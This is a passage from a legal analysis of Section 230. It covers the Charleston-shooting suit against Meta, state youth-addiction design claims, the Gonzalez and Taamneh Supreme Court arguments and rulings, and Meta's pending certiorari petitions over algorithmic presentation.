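Wyden has continued to defend the law. In his May 2023 *Wyden Statement on Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh Opinions*, he said most suits that Section 230 blocks would fail even without it, either under the First Amendment or because the plaintiffs could not prove their claims. Masnick makes the same argument.

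### The Charleston church shooting

The clearest appellate ruling for Wyden and Cox's reading since *Gonzalez* came from the Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*. In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, was in the church and later sued Meta. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm favored divisive and racist material because it kept people engaged, and that it had shown Roof content that hardened his views. Her lawyers described the algorithm as a defective product.

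In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, Keenan (2025) wrote for a majority that held the claims barred. Under the circuit's precedent, a claim treats a company as a publisher if it bases liability on the company's spreading information to others and on the information's "improper content". This is nearly the same question Wyden and Cox ask. Keenan contrasted the case with an earlier one in which the court had let a customer's insurer sue Amazon over a defective product, because that claim did not depend on what the listing said. But Pinckney's daughter could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one kind of content over another.

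Keenan compared Facebook with a newspaper editor who puts the stories most likely to sell copies at the top of the front page. The comparison answers the complaint that Facebook acted for profit, since newspapers do too. It fits personalization less well, because every reader of a newspaper gets the same front page, and an editor does not pick out the one subscriber most likely to respond to racist propaganda. But neither Keenan's test nor Wyden and Cox's depends on that difference.

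Judge Allison Rushing agreed about the news feed but dissented over groups. Quoting Katzmann, she argued that the invitation in Facebook's "Groups You Should Join" feature was the company's own speech. Wyden and Cox's test may well allow a suit over such a message, since Facebook wrote the words. The majority left the question open, noting that the complaint never alleged that Roof saw those words or joined a particular group because of them.

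The majority separately found that the complaint did not plausibly connect Roof's use of Facebook to the murders. It did not even specify how much time he had spent there. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025) reported.

### Suits over addictive design

Since then plaintiffs have done better with design claims, which blame a platform's features for the harm. The Massachusetts attorney general accused Meta of building Instagram to make children use it compulsively and of misleading the public about its safety. News From The States lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, frequent push notifications and autoplaying videos. According to the complaint, more than 300,000 teenagers in the state used Instagram every day, and Meta knew from its internal research that these features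 exploited weaknesses in the teenage brain.

In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed the state's youth addiction suit against Meta to proceed. The court reasoned that the alleged harm came from how Meta designed the platform rather than from what users posted. According to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026), Justice Dalila Wendlandt wrote for a unanimous court in April, and no state high court had considered such a case before. EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) shows that EPIC and Common Sense Media, which had both filed in *Gonzalez*, supported the state.

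Much of this ruling fits within the limits that Wyden and Cox set. If Meta misled the public about Instagram's safety, it did so in its own words. Push notifications and endless scrolling are harder cases because they deliver other people's posts, and their appeal to teenagers depends on those posts. But the state's theory does not depend on the content of any particular post. Meta could send fewer notifications at night, or put a stopping point in the feed, without removing a post or changing its rank. In that respect, the claim resembles the one over Snapchat's speed filter.

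The resemblance weakens if a plaintiff attacks the recommendation system itself. A claim that Instagram is addictive because it predicts so well which posts a child will want to see concerns the choice of what to communicate. If courts let plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by calling that choice a design feature, the Gonzalez family could have done the same, and little would remain of the publisher condition. Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, thinks Massachusetts has already gone about that far, writing that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in the state or perhaps eliminates it.

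In the Rohingya case, the Ninth Circuit tried to limit design claims by looking at the source of the harm. Judge Nelson wrote that Snapchat's filter could encourage speeding without any message from another user, whereas the harm in Myanmar came through what people posted. In a concurrence, Nelson preferred to stop such suits with ordinary product law, which usually defines a product as a tangible object. Many design claims would then fail under product law rather than Section 230.

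### When a platform can appeal

A ruling of August 10, 2026 made Section 230 less useful to platforms without changing what it covers. Thousands of suits against Meta and other companies, brought by families, school districts and state attorneys general, are before one federal trial judge in California. The judge had held that Section 230 blocked claims over some features but not others. Meta appealed immediately, arguing that the law gives it a right not to face trial. If so, Meta would lose that right by having to wait until after a trial to appeal.

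In FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen's opinion for the Ninth Circuit holds that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from suit, so Meta must ordinarily wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The court did not decide whether the trial judge had sorted the features correctly. By contrast, Massachusetts' high court had allowed Meta's early appeal in its own case before ruling against the company, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

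The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services of every size will now find it harder to end suits early. That is true when a trial judge wrongly denies a motion to dismiss. But if a platform wins the motion, as Google did in *Gonzalez*, the case still ends as quickly as before.

Wyden and Cox often called the law's protection "immunity", but their test concerns which claims the law bars, and the August ruling does not contradict that test. The drafting history of their own text also gives the court some support. Meta relied on the statute's sentence that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. As Nguyen pointed out, the version the House adopted in August 1995 lacked that sentence. Negotiators added it later and described their changes to the House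 text as minor.

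## How the Supreme Court decided the two cases

The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* on February 21, 2023, and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a suit over a different ISIS attack, the next day. The question in *Gonzalez* was whether Section 230 protected YouTube's recommendations, while the question in *Taamneh* was whether the anti-terrorism law made platforms liable for this kind of conduct at all. The Court resolved both cases by answering the *Taamneh* question.

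### Pilaf, search engines and thumbnails

Justice Thomas began by asking whether YouTube used the same algorithm for cooking videos and ISIS videos. Eric Schnapper, the Gonzalez family's lawyer, said it did. Thomas then asked what YouTube had done wrong if its software treated people interested in ISIS the same way as people interested in pilaf from Uzbekistan. Schnapper answered that the statute does not mention neutral algorithms, so neutrality could not decide whether Section 230 applied. He was right about the statute, but Thomas was also asking how an ordinary feature of YouTube could amount to helping terrorists.

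Justice Sonia Sotomayor pressed the same point. She could imagine a company working with ISIS to write software that found recruits, and she doubted Section 230 would protect the company. But aiding and abetting requires knowledge and some intent to help, and she asked how the family could prove these from a neutral algorithm. Schnapper said that officials and journalists had told the companies dozens of times what was happening, and that the rest belonged in the next day's argument.

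Justice Elena Kagan called Section 230 a "pre-algorithm statute" that judges had to apply in a "post-algorithm world". She said every service has to put some items ahead of others, and asked whether the family's theory would leave the law with any meaning. When she asked about ordinary search engines, Schnapper conceded that they too might be liable for how they rank results. Kagan said the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet" and suggested leaving the matter to Congress. She also questioned Google's position. Its lawyer, Lisa Blatt, told her that Section 230 would protect even an algorithm built to put defamatory posts in front of millions of people, and Kagan asked whether the law should go that far.

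Schnapper did not give the justices a clear line to draw. He relied heavily on thumbnails, the small preview pictures that link to videos. He said they were partly YouTube's own content because YouTube supplied the web address behind each one. The government agreed with him that Section 230 did not cover recommendations, but it rejected this argument. Blatt pointed out that the complaint never mentioned thumbnails. Justice Samuel Alito said he was "completely confused", and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said she was "thoroughly confused".

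### The brief at the argument

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reprints the official record of the argument, which lasted more than two and a half hours. Nobody mentioned Wyden, Cox or their brief, but several of their arguments came up. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh both raised the "pick, choose" language in (f)(4), and Kavanaugh said that under the family's reading, the same thing that qualifies a website for protection would also disqualify it. Schnapper replied that (f)(4) defines only access software providers, such as the companies that mailed customers diskettes in 1996, and that YouTube is a different kind of service. It would be odd for Congress to draw that line, since it would favor a company that supplies sorting tools over one that runs the same tools itself.

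Blatt defined publication as communicating information, much as Wyden and Cox had. She also argued that targeted recommendations existed before the law, but for that history she cited the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Even Schnapper accepted that the technology made no difference, saying the result would be the same if clerks at Prodigy had matched readers to posts with file cards.

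Jackson said that "the people who were crafting this statute were worried about" filth online, and that they had protected platforms only against claims that they failed to block or remove it. On that view, Section 230 has nothing to do with promoting content. Wyden and Cox, who helped craft the statute, had told the Court otherwise a month earlier, but neither Jackson nor Blatt brought that up. Blatt replied by pointing to the statute's long list of exceptions, most of which would be pointless if the protection were as narrow as Jackson supposed.

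Justice Amy Coney Barrett best anticipated the outcome when she asked whether the Court needed to decide anything about Section 230 if the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* lost. Schnapper said his clients should then have a chance to amend their complaint. Malcolm Stewart, for the government, said the Court could cancel the Ninth Circuit's judgment and send the case back.

### The Istanbul nightclub attack

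Early on January 1, 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov, whom ISIS had trained, fired more than 120 rounds into a crowd at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. He killed 39 people, including a Jordanian named Nawras Alassaf. Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 amendment to the Anti-Terrorism Act, which imposes liability on anyone "who aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the family had not alleged enough to meet that standard, and so never reached Section 230. The Ninth Circuit revived the suit and ruled against the Gonzalez family in the same opinion.

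Congress had told courts to interpret the amendment in light of *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch had killed a doctor during a burglary. His partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and may not have known of any plan to kill, but the court held her liable for the death because she had spent years keeping the accounts and handling the money from his burglaries.

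Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) sets out the three elements of the *Halberstam* test: someone committed a wrongful act that caused an injury, the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity, and the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Six factors help a court judge whether the assistance was substantial: the kind of act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, their relationship to the wrongdoer, their state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

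On May 18, 2023, the Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Thomas's opinion accepted that the family had met the first two elements but found that the claim failed on the third. Thomas considered knowledge and assistance together to identify defendants who consciously took part in another's wrong. The less a defendant helped, the more culpable its state of mind must have been, and vice versa.

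The Ninth Circuit had asked how much the platforms helped ISIS as an organization, and found that they were central to its growth. Thomas said it should have asked how much they helped with the nightclub attack. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that Masharipov had ever used them. A defendant can be liable for all of a group's crimes if its help is pervasive and deliberate enough, as Hamilton's was. But the companies had dealt with ISIS at arm's length, as they did with more than a billion other users, and holding them liable for that would make them liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

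The family's strongest point was that the companies knew ISIS was using their services and did too little about it. Thomas answered that courts rarely treat a failure to act as aiding and abetting, and that the family had identified no legal duty to remove ISIS's accounts. For example, a telephone company does not aid a drug deal by failing to cut off the dealer's service. The Court also rejected the claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, because the family had not alleged in its complaint how much money was involved or what the videos contained.

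### Algorithms as infrastructure

The family argued that recommending ISIS videos, unlike merely hosting them, was active help. Thomas disagreed. *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes long excerpts in which he described the algorithms as "merely part of that infrastructure" through which all content passes. He wrote that they appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" because they matched any item with any user likely to view it, and that the companies had at most "stood back and watched" once the software was running.

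By "agnostic," Thomas meant that the algorithms did not favor ISIS over anyone else. They still took account of what was in a video, since he wrote in the same passage that they sort partly by information in the content. His description of the companies as bystanders is harder to accept as an account of how recommendation systems work, because a company that keeps retraining its software to hold people's attention is not passive. But nobody had alleged that the companies adjusted their software to benefit ISIS, which was the adjustment that mattered for a claim of aiding terrorism.

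Thomas was describing allegations, and he limited the point to the algorithms "as presented here". He said a platform might be liable if it "consciously and selectively chose to promote" a particular terrorist group's content. A company might also be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way. His example was a drug distributor that had mailed far more morphine than any legitimate customer would need.

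Jackson joined the opinion but wrote separately to stress how narrow it was. She wrote that cases with "different allegations and different records may lead to different conclusions" (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). She added that the common-law principles the Court used to interpret this statute would not necessarily apply in other areas of law. A plaintiff who sues over a defective product or a careless design can therefore argue that *Taamneh* has little to do with the claim.

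### Three pages on *Gonzalez*

The Court decided *Gonzalez* the same day in an unsigned, three-page opinion. It said that the Gonzalez family's allegations of aiding and abetting were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*. The Ninth Circuit had also rejected the family's claim about advertising revenue, and the family had not challenged that ruling. So "much (if not all)" of the complaint seemed to fail whether or not Section 230 applied. The Court declined to address Section 230, vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and remanded the case for reconsideration in light of *Taamneh*.

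The Supreme Court vacated, or canceled, the Ninth Circuit's judgment. The Ninth Circuit's 2021 ruling that Section 230 protected YouTube's recommendations therefore no longer bound anyone, although the Supreme Court had not said it was wrong. This changed little in practice on the West Coast, because the Supreme Court left in place the heroin-forum precedent that the ruling had relied on.

Wyden and Cox had asked the Court to uphold the ruling for Google. If it had done so for their reasons, courts throughout the country would have had to follow that ruling. Instead, Google avoided a likely loss of its legal protection but also lost a favorable precedent, and the family's side got no ruling that recommendations fall outside Section 230. No justice wrote anything for or against the two-part test.

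An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), criticizes the Court for avoiding the question. It argues that judges should consider Section 230 first, because Congress wanted to spare platforms the burden of litigation as well as liability, and that the Court could have ruled narrowly on thumbnails. Neither suggestion is convincing. A court that dismisses a suit because the plaintiff has no claim spares the platform just as much litigation as one that dismisses it under Section 230. A decision about thumbnails would have settled a point that the complaint did not raise. The comment is more convincing about the harm of leaving the question open, which has burdened lower courts and litigants since.

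### Two uses of "neutral"

In *Taamneh*, Thomas treated the algorithms' neutrality as evidence that the companies had not knowingly joined in a terrorist attack. The Ninth Circuit had used neutrality differently in *Gonzalez*, reasoning that Section 230 protects neutral algorithms because a tool that treats all content alike does not make a platform responsible for any of it. *Taamneh* does not support that reading of Section 230, because Twitter had not raised the statute in the lower courts and the ruling does not depend on it.

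Stewart had drawn this distinction at the argument, saying that neutrality was irrelevant under Section 230 but a big part of the analysis under the anti-terrorism law. That is why the government could oppose Google on Section 230 and still support Twitter the next day. Blatt agreed that Section 230 does not depend on neutrality, but she took this to mean that it protects biased algorithms too. Gorsuch noted that the statute does not contain the words "neutral tools" and doubted that any algorithm designed to maximize profit is neutral.

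Two examples show why answering one question may not settle the other. If an even-handed algorithm spread a post that falsely called a shopkeeper a thief, *Taamneh* would not defeat a libel suit against the platform, because someone who repeats a libel can owe damages without having wanted to help its author. The platform would need Section 230. If a platform deliberately pushed ISIS videos to likely recruits, *Taamneh* would leave room for liability, and whether victims could sue would depend on Section 230. Stewart said they could. Blatt said Section 230 would still protect the platform unless it was colluding with ISIS, in which case the exemption for federal crimes would apply. But courts have read that exemption to cover prosecutions and not suits for damages, so it might not help a victim's family.

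Wyden and Cox were more cautious than Google about this second case, since footnote 3 of their brief left open whether Section 230 covers other kinds of algorithms.

### Petitions since 2023

The Court has had further chances to decide. In the Charleston case, *M.P. v. Meta*, the victim's daughter asked it to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling that Section 230 barred her suit. Meta argued against review in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), and the Court declined to hear the case that October. Such a refusal sets no precedent. The case also had the weakness that defeated *Gonzalez*. The Fourth Circuit had found no plausible link between Facebook and the murders, so the claim might have failed even if she had won on Section 230.

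The next petition, *Doe v. X Corp.*, came from two plaintiffs who said Twitter had been too slow to remove sexual videos of them as boys. The Florida Attorney General's *Brief of Florida and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae* (2026) supported the petition. In April, X Corp. urged the justices not to hear the case, arguing in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit had applied a "longstanding consensus interpretation" of the law.

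Four months later Meta told the Court that there was no consensus. It had lost in Nevada, whose supreme court let the state sue over features that allegedly addict children, reasoning that the claims concerned Meta's design and not the content of users' posts. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, No. 26-185, alleges an 8–4 split over whether Section 230 protects decisions about how to present other people's content. Meta counts the First, Second, Fifth, Ninth and D.C. Circuits, the supreme courts of Texas and Wisconsin, and New York's Appellate Division on its side. It counts the Third and Fourth Circuits and the high courts of Massachusetts and Nevada on the other.

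The conflict among the courts is real. The Third Circuit acknowledged in *Anderson* that it might be departing from other courts, and Massachusetts discussed the disagreement at length. But the split is less clear than Meta's petition suggests. Meta counts the Fourth Circuit among its opponents because of *Henderson v. Source for Public Data*, the 2022 decision behind that court's "improper content" test. Yet Meta won the Charleston case under the same test, a ruling the petition does not cite. Google did not regard *Henderson* as unfavorable in 2023 either, when Blatt told Barrett that it was "like 96 percent correct". New York's place in the count has also become less certain, because the state's highest court has since upheld the Buffalo ruling while saying little about recommendations.

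Nevada can also distinguish its case from most of those Meta relies on. In those cases, someone was hurt through what another user posted or arranged online: a drug sale, a gun sale, sex trafficking, a terrorist attack. Nevada says the harm to children comes from how long Meta's features keep them online, whatever they are watching. A court could bar the first kind of claim and allow the second without contradicting itself. Meta replies that the features are harmful only because they deliver content people want to see, and that deciding how much to show, for how long and to whom is what publishers do.

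Meta's argument from the ordinary meaning of "publisher" and the list in (f)(4) closely follows Wyden and Cox's, although it does not cite them. Meta wants a broader rule that would bar suits over nearly any choice about presentation, while their test could allow some suits over notifications or endless scrolling. Meta has also asked the Court to decide whether the First Amendment protects these choices, since Nevada's court held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment did.

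MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports that Meta filed a second petition later in August, over its loss in Massachusetts. As of early December 2026 there were no reports that the justices had acted on the Nevada petition. Even if they take it, they may not answer the question they left open in *Gonzalez*. Meta says Nevada is attacking endless scroll, autoplay, posts that vanish after a day, visible likes and notifications. The Court could decide whether a suit over those features treats Meta as a publisher without deciding whether a recommendation is the platform's own content.
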